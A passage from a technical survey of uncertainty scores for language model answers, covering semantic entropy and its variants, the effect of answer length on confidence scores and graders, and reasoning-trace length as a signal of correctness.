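| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The last column measures how often the test treats surface variation as a difference in meaning. If all answers to a question mean the same, every disagreement with the human is a pair that the test wrongly separated. The entailment classifier separated 11% of these pairs and the judge separated 20%. With 100 answers, separating 11% of the pairs could mean that the test put six answers together in a second class. Semantic entropy would then be 0.23 nats instead of zero. At 20%, it would be about 0.35, slightly more than the paraphrase set gets for its real disagreement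 about Lyon.

These rates come from one annotator and one set of questions, and a newer judge than GPT-4o-mini may do better. But *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups factual claims by two-way entailment, also reports missed matches. A language model rated its groups 4.17 out of 5 for quality and put the rate of wrongly omitted claims at 13.8%. The manual check in *Calibrated?* would not have found such omissions, because it tested only whether the answers within each of 50 groups were alike. That can reveal wrong merges but not a meaning split between two groups.

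### Matches that do not chain

Sorting answers into classes requires sameness to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Logical implication in both directions is transitive, but a classifier's labels may not be, since it labels each pair separately. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive in general. Suppose the embeddings of three answers lie in one plane, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle one has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each of the others, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.50. With a threshold of 0.8, the middle answer matches both of the others, but they don't match each other.

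A tolerant judge can cause the same problem. Suppose it accepts one added detail but not two, so that "July 1969" matches both "1969" and "20 July 1969", but those two don't match each other. If a program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing class, the order of the answers affects how certain the model looks. If "July 1969" comes first, all three answers form one class and the entropy is zero. If "1969" comes first and "July 1969" second, "20 July 1969" starts a new class and the entropy is 0.64.

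*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) describes a grouping method that is susceptible to this problem. The method takes the first ungrouped response as a seed and groups it with every other ungrouped response that is similar enough.

*HEDGE* (2025), on hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of matches, so the classes do not depend on order. The three Moon answers then always form one class. But a long chain can connect answers with very different meanings. HEDGE therefore adds a filter that keeps contradictory answers from merging, while the method in *What and Whose Knowledge?* breaks up large groups afterwards.

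Asking a language model to group all the answers in one prompt also avoids inconsistent pairwise judgments, where A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C, because the model gives each answer a single group number. But the model may still group the answers differently if they appear in another order.

### Sameness as a matter of degree

Another approach uses the similarities between answers directly instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house". Their method puts the similarities between all $n$ answers into a matrix $K$ with one row and one column per answer.

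The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, must be 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then also add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

$$\text{KLE} = -\operatorname{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

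For two answers with similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the matrix is

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the answers have nothing in common, $s = 0$, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, as for two equally likely meanings. If $s = 0.8$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. If $s = 1$, the entropy is zero. A hard threshold would give 0.69 for every similarity below it and zero for the rest.

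Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of kernel language entropy. For the paraphrase set, the matching kernel matrix has 0.1 in every entry of the nine-by-nine block for the Paris answers, 0.1 on the diagonal for Lyon, and zeros everywhere else. Its only nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33, the same as the semantic entropy.

In their experiments, they derive the similarities from an entailment classifier, which they apply to each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two scores is the weight $W_{ij}$ of the link between the answers. From these weights they form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight, and compute the heat kernel $e^{-tL}$. The similarity between two answers is the amount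 of heat that would reach one if it started at the other and spread along the links for a time $t$. They then rescale the matrix so that its trace is 1.

With the default of $t = 0.3$, ten answers that all entail one another get a score of 0.15. Ten answers with only neutral labels get 1.30, and ten that all contradict one another get 2.30. Semantic entropy would give 2.30 in both of the last two cases. The score is useful for ranking questions, but it isn't a direct estimate of the entropy over meanings, since even complete agreement doesn't give zero.

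Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five question sets and asked for full-sentence answers. Average AUROC rose from 0.70 with semantic entropy to 0.79 with the heat kernel for Llama 2 70B Chat, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B Instruct. The improvement was much smaller for models without instruction tuning. In one of their examples, Llama 2 answered correctly, but semantic entropy was high because the classifier found only two of the sampled answers equivalent. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison of eleven scores, kernel language entropy ranked between first and third, level with the network score $U_{EigV}$ and well above semantic entropy.

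The heat kernel seems to have an advantage only when answers are long enough to partly agree with each other. When Nguyen and colleagues asked six models for the briefest possible answers, the kernel did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of them.

Hard grouping quickly becomes unreliable as the number of optional details grows. Suppose a model includes each of five true details in its answer half the time, independently of the others. Two answers entail each other only if they include the same details, which happens in 1 of 32 pairs on average, compared with half of pairs when there is only one optional detail.

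Nguyen and colleagues designed semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE) for such cases. With $f(a_i, a_j)$ for the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ for a scale factor, usually 1, it is

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

The inner sum is large when an answer has many close neighbours, and the minus sign means that a larger sum gives lower uncertainty. The exponential gives close neighbours more weight than distant ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this weighting makes SNNE less sensitive to a single odd answer than plain averages of similarity. SNNE equals discrete semantic entropy for a suitable choice of $f$.

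On short answers, SNNE's gain over discrete semantic entropy was larger for models that gave longer answers. AUROC rose by 0.01 for Llama2-7B, whose answers averaged 2.3 words, and by 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, whose answers averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words. On the summaries and email subject lines, SNNE's rejection score was 0.26 against 0.14 for discrete semantic entropy with Rouge-L grading, and 0.64 against 0.37 with BERTScore.

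### How surface form comes back in

Graded similarity can bring back the dependence on wording that grouping was meant to remove, because a score between 0 and 1 may reflect shared style as well as shared meaning. For example, although the S in SNNE stands for "semantic", Nguyen and colleagues tested it using Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap, as the similarity function $f$.

The paraphrase set and the city set illustrate the effects of that choice. The table lists each score under its default settings. The entailment versions use a classifier that is assumed to make no mistakes. In every row, a lower number means less uncertainty.

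| Score | Paraphrase set | City set |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.53 | 1.91 |
| SNNE, with $f = 1$ for same meaning and 0 otherwise | −3.16 | −2.71 |
| SNNE, with Rouge-L | −2.88 | −3.19 |

With Rouge-L as the similarity function $f$, SNNE rates the model as more certain when it names four cities than when it names Paris nine times out of ten. The error comes from Rouge-L, since the same formula ranks the two cases correctly when $f$ measures meaning.

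Yet Rouge-L worked best in practice. On the summaries and subject lines graded with BERTScore, SNNE scored 0.64 with Rouge-L, 0.57 with entailment probabilities and 0.56 with embeddings. The choice made little difference for translation. Across the summarisation and translation tests, SNNE scored only 0.02 to 0.06 higher than plain average word overlap, so much of its gain over grouping on these tasks may come from word overlap. Word overlap can predict errors on these tasks if models word correct outputs more consistently than wrong ones.

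Embeddings are supposed to depend less on wording. Grewal and colleagues use them to compute a score, one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, but wording still affects it in their own examples. The score would be 0.03 for the two mitochondria answers and 0.11 for the two answers about ice. The answers agree in both cases, so the ice question looks nearly four times as uncertain mainly because its answers differ more in form.

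The embedding score still beat semantic entropy with three models on three sets of short-answer questions. On one set, made up of real questions from Google users, Grewal and colleagues set the cut-off for each score where it best separated right from wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding score accepted 78% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. The embedding score also accepted more of both with the other two models. One would expect this from a test that treats reworded answers as equivalent but sometimes does the same with answers that differ in meaning, although it could simply reflect where the cut-offs fell.

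Kernel language entropy with entailment labels is less sensitive to shared style, but added detail still affects it. If only one of two answers includes a true detail, the entailment label in one direction becomes neutral, which lowers the weight of the link between the answers from 2 to 1.5. Nikitin and colleagues left kernels built from embeddings for later work.

### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the mainstream uncertainty methods are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Unsupervised clustering groups data by similarity, without labels to show whether the groups are right. Semantic entropy and $U_{EigV}$ clearly fit this definition. Kernel language entropy and SNNE don't have to assign answers to groups, but Chen and colleagues count them as variants of semantic entropy because they also measure how far apart the samples are.

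Their case is weaker for P(True), where the model judges its own answer. They plot the internal states of Qwen2.5-32B and find that answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from those states, so we should expect some separation however it judges the answer. They also acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover token-level entropy, ensembles of models, or classifiers trained on correctness labels.

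The low agreement between methods is more telling. Chen and colleagues used each of three scores to select the 10% most uncertain questions in QASC, a set of science questions. Based on the overlap they report, semantic entropy and $U_{EigV}$ shared about 24% of their selections, although both start from judgements of whether answers mean the same. Semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15%, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. At least two of the three must therefore be poor guides to which questions are most uncertain.

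One objection that Chen and colleagues anticipate is that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes, even if the belief is false. They reply that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already accept this when they compute AUROC against correctness labels. That is a fair standard for scores in use, but it isn't an argument against better tests of sameness. Such tests can only remove errors in grouping, and even a perfect one would correctly put a repeated mistake in one group.

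Another objection is that adjustable settings, such as the entailment threshold, let engineers adapt a score to their needs. Chen and colleagues accept choosing a cut-off for a finished score, but object to a score that changes greatly with its settings. They want researchers to report AUROC averaged over a setting's whole range instead of at its best value. McCabe and colleagues' embedding results support the concern about sensitivity to settings. For questions with several meanings, they used normalised mutual information, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical, to measure how well the embedding clusters matched the human's grouping. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the distance limit rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

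## Answer length in confidence scores and in grading

Many confidence scores, including the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities, start from the probability of each output, which depends on how many tokens the output has. Better tests of whether two outputs mean the same thing don't remove this effect of length.

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of $0.9^5 = 0.59$, while a 15-token paraphrase has $0.9^{15} = 0.21$. The paraphrase would need an average of 0.965 per token to match the shorter answer. *Confidence over Time* (2026) describes this bias against longer answers as severe and sequence probability as unsuitable for long-form reasoning.

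The geometric mean gives both answers 0.9, but only because every token in the example is equally probable. In a real answer, one or two tokens usually settle the content and the rest follow from grammar or repeat the question. Suppose the token that names the answer has a probability of 0.3, and nine filler tokens have 0.99 each. The geometric mean is

$$\left(0.3 \times 0.99^9\right)^{1/10} = 0.88.$$

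The bare answer would have scored 0.3, so the padding hides the model's uncertainty. With nineteen filler tokens, the score rises to 0.93. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.85 would rank below both padded answers, although the model is far surer of it. Without length correction, the ten-token answer scores 0.27, which is a better guide in this case.

Real outputs show the same reversal. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability rises steadily over the course of a response, which gives longer responses a higher average. The paper attributes this rise to the model becoming more confident about the continuation as the preceding text gets longer.

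Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the trend in both directions by fitting a straight line to each uncertainty score as a function of output length, on normalised scales. A positive slope means that longer outputs look more uncertain. Their perplexity score is the average negative log-probability per token, which ranks outputs the same way as the geometric mean. Mean token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over all positions. The last column gives the slope for output quality. All figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

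| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

On the summaries, dividing by length replaced a bias against long outputs with a larger bias in their favour.

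### Weighting tokens by relevance

One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that answer the question. The general form is

$$\bar p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)^{w_i},$$

with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Equal weights of $1/N$ give the geometric mean.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, delete one token at a time and use a sentence-similarity model to compare the text before and after. A token's relevance is one minus the similarity, and its weight is its relevance divided by the total relevance of all tokens. If the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and the answer is "density of an object", most of the weight should go to "density". In answers that OPT-13B gave to CoQA questions, most tokens had low relevance, but together they accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. The uncertainty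 score that uses these weights is called TokenSAR.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, keep half of the weight equal and distribute the other half by importance:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2N} + \frac{u_i}{2}.$$

The importance values $u_i$ come from removing a phrase and using a small answer-checking model to check whether the shortened answer still matches the full one. A phrase gets a high value if removing it changes the verdict, and that value is divided equally among its tokens. The values for all tokens add up to 1.

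In the padded example, MARS would ideally put all the importance on the answer token, giving that token a weight of 0.55 and the response a score of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the geometric mean. More padding could never raise the score above 0.55, because the answer token always keeps at least half of the weight. TokenSAR has no such limit. If the similarity model rates the answer token at 0.9 and each filler token at 0.1, nine filler tokens have the same total weight as the answer token, and the score is 0.54. With nineteen filler tokens, the score rises to 0.67.

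The same dilution can happen inside a word. A model may write "Shakespeare" as two tokens, "Shake" and "speare", and the second is almost certain to follow the first. When Bakman and colleagues gave all of a phrase's importance to its most certain token, AUROC for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA dropped from 0.751 to 0.699, slightly below the geometric mean's 0.702.

Other methods weight tokens by the model's own attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) prompts the model to judge its answer and, without using the verdict, weights each token by the attention it receives during that judgment. A true but unnecessary mention of Buzz Aldrin should hardly affect the score of an answer about Neil Armstrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses attention to select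 the tokens in longer outputs that are relevant to the answer.

Bakman and colleagues tested MARS with five models on three sets of short factual questions, using GPT-3.5 to grade the answers. Replacing the geometric mean with MARS raised AUROC by 0.028 on average, with gains ranging from 0.013 on WebQA to 0.049 on TriviaQA. On 415 medical questions, where answers often needed several sentences of explanation, AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. The medical test covered one model and one question set, but the small gain is a poor sign for a method meant to help with long answers.

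*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) offers a comparison that looks independent, although the two teams overlap. It proposes a fourth scoring rule, LARS, a small network that takes as input the question, the answer and the probability of each token, and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the answer is right. The table averages the paper's AUROC values over five models. The left pair of columns shows results for scoring the model's main answer alone, and the right pair shows results for using each rule inside semantic entropy.

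| Scoring rule | TriviaQA, answer alone | Natural Questions, answer alone | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MARS | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| TokenSAR | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| LARS | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Relevance weights help a little when scoring a single answer, but not reliably. On Llama 2 13B, MARS did worse than the geometric mean on both question sets. The weights add almost nothing once the samples are grouped by meaning. Some recent work still uses MARS. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, adopts it in place of length-normalised scoring.

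LARS may do better partly because a weight can only change how much a token's probability counts. Yaldiz and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the tallest building "might be" the Burj Khalifa. The model can give "might" a high probability even though the word expresses doubt. They also found that Llama 2 7B gave date tokens higher probabilities than names of people, although it was about equally accurate on both. Weighting tokens by relevance would not correct for that. But LARS is trained on correctness labels and can use any cue that predicts them, including length, so its better results don't show that it ignores length.

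### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues leave the token weights alone and correct the finished score. They collect outputs $y$ with their uncertainty scores $u(y)$ and fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length $|y|$:

$$\hat u(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta.$$

For a new output, they subtract the score that the line predicts for its length:

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat u(y).$$

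The residual shows whether the output looks more or less uncertain than usual for its length. Fitting the line requires no correctness labels, and the method works for any numerical score.

They tested it on eight datasets from WMT14 and WMT19 for translation into English, and on XSum and GSM8K. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, for translation only, EuroLLM 9B. COMET, a neural model, graded the translations. For XSum and GSM8K they used an extended version that also needs labels. The table shows the average change in the rejection score, which runs from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

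| Uncertainty score | Translation | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

So the correction helps scores that already divide by length, which agrees with the slopes above. A stricter test compares the best corrected score with the best uncorrected one, and for Llama on translation these average 0.55 and 0.47. On GSM8K the gain is 0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma, because agreement among samples was already about as good as the corrected single-output scores. For the strongest score, mean token entropy, a cubic trend did about as well as a linear one on Llama's translations, and a quadratic trend did worse.

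### If hard questions cause long answers

One objection to keeping only the residual is that length can be evidence. On competition mathematics, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.84 to 0.93 for output length alone.

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, of which 90 are right, and 100 long ones, of which 50 are right. A score that only prefers short answers has an AUROC of 0.74. The regression line explains this score completely, so every residual is zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The objection is therefore correct for the basic version of the method, and the situation isn't far-fetched. When Agnimo and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter Llama model write responses based on a supplied text, the share with hallucinations rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. (They found no recurring dependence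 on length among the uncertainty scores they tested, so the bias is a property of particular formulas and tasks and not of confidence scores in general.)

Vashurin and colleagues' answer is to measure how quality depends on length and put that part back. With quality grades $q$ for the training outputs, they fit a second line, $\hat q(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma$, and compute

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat u(y) - \hat q(y).$$

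If accuracy falls with length, $\delta$ is negative and longer outputs get extra uncertainty. In the example with 200 answers, this restores the AUROC of 0.74. $u$ and $q$ must be on comparable scales because the formula adds them.

Accuracy on GSM8K falls as solutions get longer, which helps explain the results there. Sequence probability already makes longer solutions look more uncertain, so replacing its slope changes little, and Llama's rejection score goes from 0.32 to 0.33. Perplexity wrongly makes longer solutions look less uncertain, and the correction raises its rejection score from 0.30 to 0.38. At least part of that gain comes from adding length as evidence rather than from removing bias.

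For translation, Vashurin and colleagues use the basic version, arguing that translation quality hardly depends on length. Their regressions support this only roughly. They tested 72 combinations of model, translation set and grader, and the trend was statistically significant at the 5% level in 45 of them, though mostly small. The grader XComet rated longer translations from Finnish higher for all three models, and the correction worsened the rejection score of mean token entropy for all three, by 0.02 or 0.03. But XComet also rated longer translations from Russian in WMT19 higher, and there the correction improved the same score by 0.10 to 0.19. A trend in quality is therefore a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to predict whether the correction will help.

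Reward models score answers during the training of language models. For these models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) asks only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is held fixed, which is a more precise target than a score with no length trend. The researchers test this on grade-school mathematics by comparing a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The paper also cites earlier evidence that length corrections for reward models often go too far.

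The extended method doesn't guarantee that a confidence score meets this target. It adds the same amount of uncertainty to every output of a given length, whether the length comes from a hard problem or from a prompt that asked for every step. The trend it adds back is also only as accurate as the grader. On the Russian set from WMT19, COMET rated longer translations slightly worse and XComet rated them better, for the same outputs from each of the three models, so at least one of these trends must come partly from the grader.

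### Graders with the same bias

A biased grader can also make a poor confidence score look good. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separate two kinds of grading error. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their expression for the measured AUROC then simplifies to

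$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, true values of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.74 and 0.66, which are too low but in the correct order.

The order can change if the grader's errors depend on something that also affects the score. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each are correct. Length then doesn't predict correctness, and a score that is higher for short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader rejects half of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC is 0.63.

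Rouge-L can mark a correct answer wrong because it contains extra words, which lower the score in the usual F1 version. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris." scores 0.29, below both of the common cut-offs, 0.3 and 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They ran eight uncertainty scores on four models with about 7 billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). Each answer was one brief but complete sentence. They then changed only the grader. The seven graders were word-overlap measures such as Rouge-L, embedding measures such as BERTScore, and two model judges (Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree).

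The graders were checked against four people, who judged whether each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B matched the reference. The two model judges agreed best with the people. Rouge-L recall came next, with a cut-off that required all of the reference's words to appear in the answer in the same order. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with them, and their agreement depended heavily on the cut-off. Among answers on which all four people agreed, Rouge-L F1 was higher for shorter ones, whereas AlignScore didn't vary with length.

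Two of the baselines, the number of tokens and the number of characters in the answer, contain no information about the model's confidence. They were competitive with real uncertainty scores under word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the model judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed from one grader to another, though rankings were more stable among the three graders that agreed best with people.

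Length can also affect grades in ways other than word overlap. In the mathematics results above, the grader marked a response wrong if it couldn't match it to one of the offered options, and these unmatched responses were longer, especially from Google's Gemma models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* discloses this but still treats its length signal as real. That is plausible, since longer solutions to harder problems would produce the same pattern, but some of the very high AUROC values may be due to the grader.

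### Results graded by ROUGE

An F1 grader such as Rouge-L makes confidence scores look too good if they favor short answers and too bad if they favor long ones. This bias is most likely to distort comparisons between a raw score and its length-corrected version. Duan and colleagues graded with Rouge-L at a cut-off of 0.5. Averaged over four chat models and two question sets, uncorrected string entropy had an AUROC of 0.675, ahead of both length-corrected string entropy (0.644) and semantic entropy (0.653). TokenSAR, at 0.678, barely beat uncorrected string entropy. One can't tell from these numbers whether length correction hurts or whether the grader inflated the AUROC of uncorrected entropy.

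They also added the probabilities of similar samples to each sample's own probability, which raised the average to 0.727 with raw sequence probabilities and to 0.724 with TokenSAR's weighted ones. The weighted version has no built-in penalty on long outputs, so that penalty can't explain most of this gain.

The same question arises for some of the evidence on paraphrase. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with Rouge-L, and semantic entropy's lead over length-corrected string entropy was small enough that a shared bias could have produced or hidden it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on longer outputs, lexical similarity kept its lead when BERTScore replaced Rouge-L. This support is weaker because BERTScore is one of the embedding measures under which the length baselines did well in Santilli and colleagues' tests, though those covered only question answering. Farquhar and colleagues' main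 2024 results don't have this problem because GPT-4 graded the answers.

Santilli and colleagues recommend grading with a model judge, after checking it against human labels on each new task. A model judge can still share errors with a confidence score, most obviously when the same model produces both. Rouge-L recall takes less compute and doesn't penalise long answers, but when the correct answer is "Paris", it gives "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" the same score as "Paris". To check existing results, researchers can rank the outputs by length alone and evaluate that ranking with the original grader. If length does about as well as the published confidence score, they need to regrade the answers before concluding that the score captures anything more than length.

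## The number of reasoning steps as noise and as evidence

Length varies most in reasoning traces, where a model can write from a few sentences to thousands of tokens before it answers. On the bike-trip problem, output C reached 25 miles in three sentences, while D took six numbered steps. Two traces with the same answer can differ in length because one splits the same reasoning into smaller steps, or repeats or checks finished work. A trace can also be longer because the model had difficulty with the problem and needed more steps or tried approaches that failed.

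A longer reasoning trace is less likely to be right only when the problem's difficulty made it longer, because a habit of numbering every step or checking every answer lengthens traces on easy and hard problems alike.

### What extra steps do to a score

Suppose a trace has three steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it. The table compares this trace with three that are twice as long.

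| Trace | Steps | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.9 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same text, with each step cut in two | 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| The three steps, then a three-step check at 0.99 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Six different steps at 0.9, all of them necessary | 6 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Cutting a step in two doesn't change the product, because the probabilities of the halves multiply to give the probability of the whole step, but it raises the average per step. Finer division usually also adds text, such as D's step labels, and each added token lowers the product a little. Adding a check has a similar effect. The model mostly repeats itself, so the new steps are easy to predict and the average rises, although the answer is the same.

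Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each necessary step in a trace. As the number of steps rises from three to six, the product of these probabilities falls from 0.73 to 0.53, while their geometric mean stays at 0.90. If each step also had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole trace would be correct 73% of the time with three steps and 53% with six. Averaging therefore removes the one effect of length that is evidence, which is that each additional necessary step adds another chance of error. A sum of negative log-probabilities keeps this effect because it ranks traces in the same order as the product.

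The product loses this advantage if a judge scores each step separately. If the judge gives every step 0.95, the product is 0.86 for a three-step argument and 0.74 for the same argument split into six steps, because the judge's scores for the two halves of a step don't multiply to its score for the whole step.

A plain count of steps or tokens can't distinguish the three longer traces from one another. It can still predict errors if real traces differ in length mainly because the problems differ in difficulty.

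### Trace length as a confidence score

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests such a count, using the number of tokens in each trace and treating a longer trace as a sign of lower confidence. The main tests used four reasoning models, which have had extra training to write long traces before answering. All four have 32 billion parameters and started from versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers gave them 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, including trivia, science, medicine and predictions of people's income from census data, and had a language model grade the answers.

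For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence, with three prompts. The table shows AUROC averaged over the ten question sets and three prompts.

| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| iw-SFT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
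| R1-Distill | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Trace length did about as well as stated confidence for the reasoning models. It did about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer, so it doesn't depend on the model discussing its own confidence. Devic and colleagues combined the two scores by rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1 and adding them. The sum did better than either score alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set, so length and stated confidence must contain partly different information.

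Two smaller reasoning models, each with 7 billion parameters, gave weaker results. Their averages for trace length ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 across models and prompts, compared with 0.56 to 0.57 for the comparison model, which had no reasoning training.

For the four large reasoning models, trace length had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The models answered fewer than half of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, and Devic and colleagues warn that trace length may work poorly where models are mostly wrong.

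They conclude that the signal appears only after reasoning training, but their tables include an exception. When the prompt asked for five guesses, trace length had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared with 0.72 for R1-Distill on the same questions.

### Is length only a measure of difficulty?

If harder questions lead to both longer traces and more errors, difficulty alone could explain why trace length predicts correctness. Devic and colleagues tested this with OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K, which a language model had labeled by difficulty level. Trace length still predicted correctness better than chance among problems of the same level.

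This shows that trace length adds information beyond the assigned difficulty level, but it may not add any beyond difficulty itself, because problems within a level can still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might follow trace length more closely.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*. They gave eight models 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. The table shows the Spearman correlation of two quantities with this difficulty, averaged over the models.

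| Quantity | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, correct answers only | E2H-AMC, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Solution length correlated with difficulty much more strongly than mean token entropy did, which fits the example where averaging hid the extra steps. The correlation also held among problems the model solved, so a model writes more on problems that other models find hard even when its own answer is right. A score based on length will therefore assign lower confidence to those correct answers.

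The difficulty measure correlated only moderately with human difficulty labels (0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC), and Bao and colleagues note that length also reflects how verbose a model is.

Difficulty helps rank answers to different questions but is much less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question. Devic and colleagues generated one answer per question, so their results don't show whether the longer of two traces for the same question is more likely to be wrong.

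Knowing which problems are hard doesn't always lead to better decisions. Bao and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which problems to send from a weaker model to a stronger one, GPT-5.5. Their own rule picked problems on which the weaker model's answers were moderately inconsistent when the wording changed. Among the simpler rules, random choice did best in three of four settings and solution length did best in the other. One reason is that a stronger model can also fail on the hardest problems. The test had only 280 problems per weaker model, so it is a weak basis for ranking the rules.

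### Length bias from training

Training could also make wrong answers longer for reasons that have nothing to do with uncertainty. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. An answer $y$ with advantage $A(y)$, which is positive for better answers and negative for worse ones, contributes to the training objective with a weight per token of

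$$\frac{A(y)}{|y|}.$$

Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 a weight per token of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore penalises each token of a long wrong answer less. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

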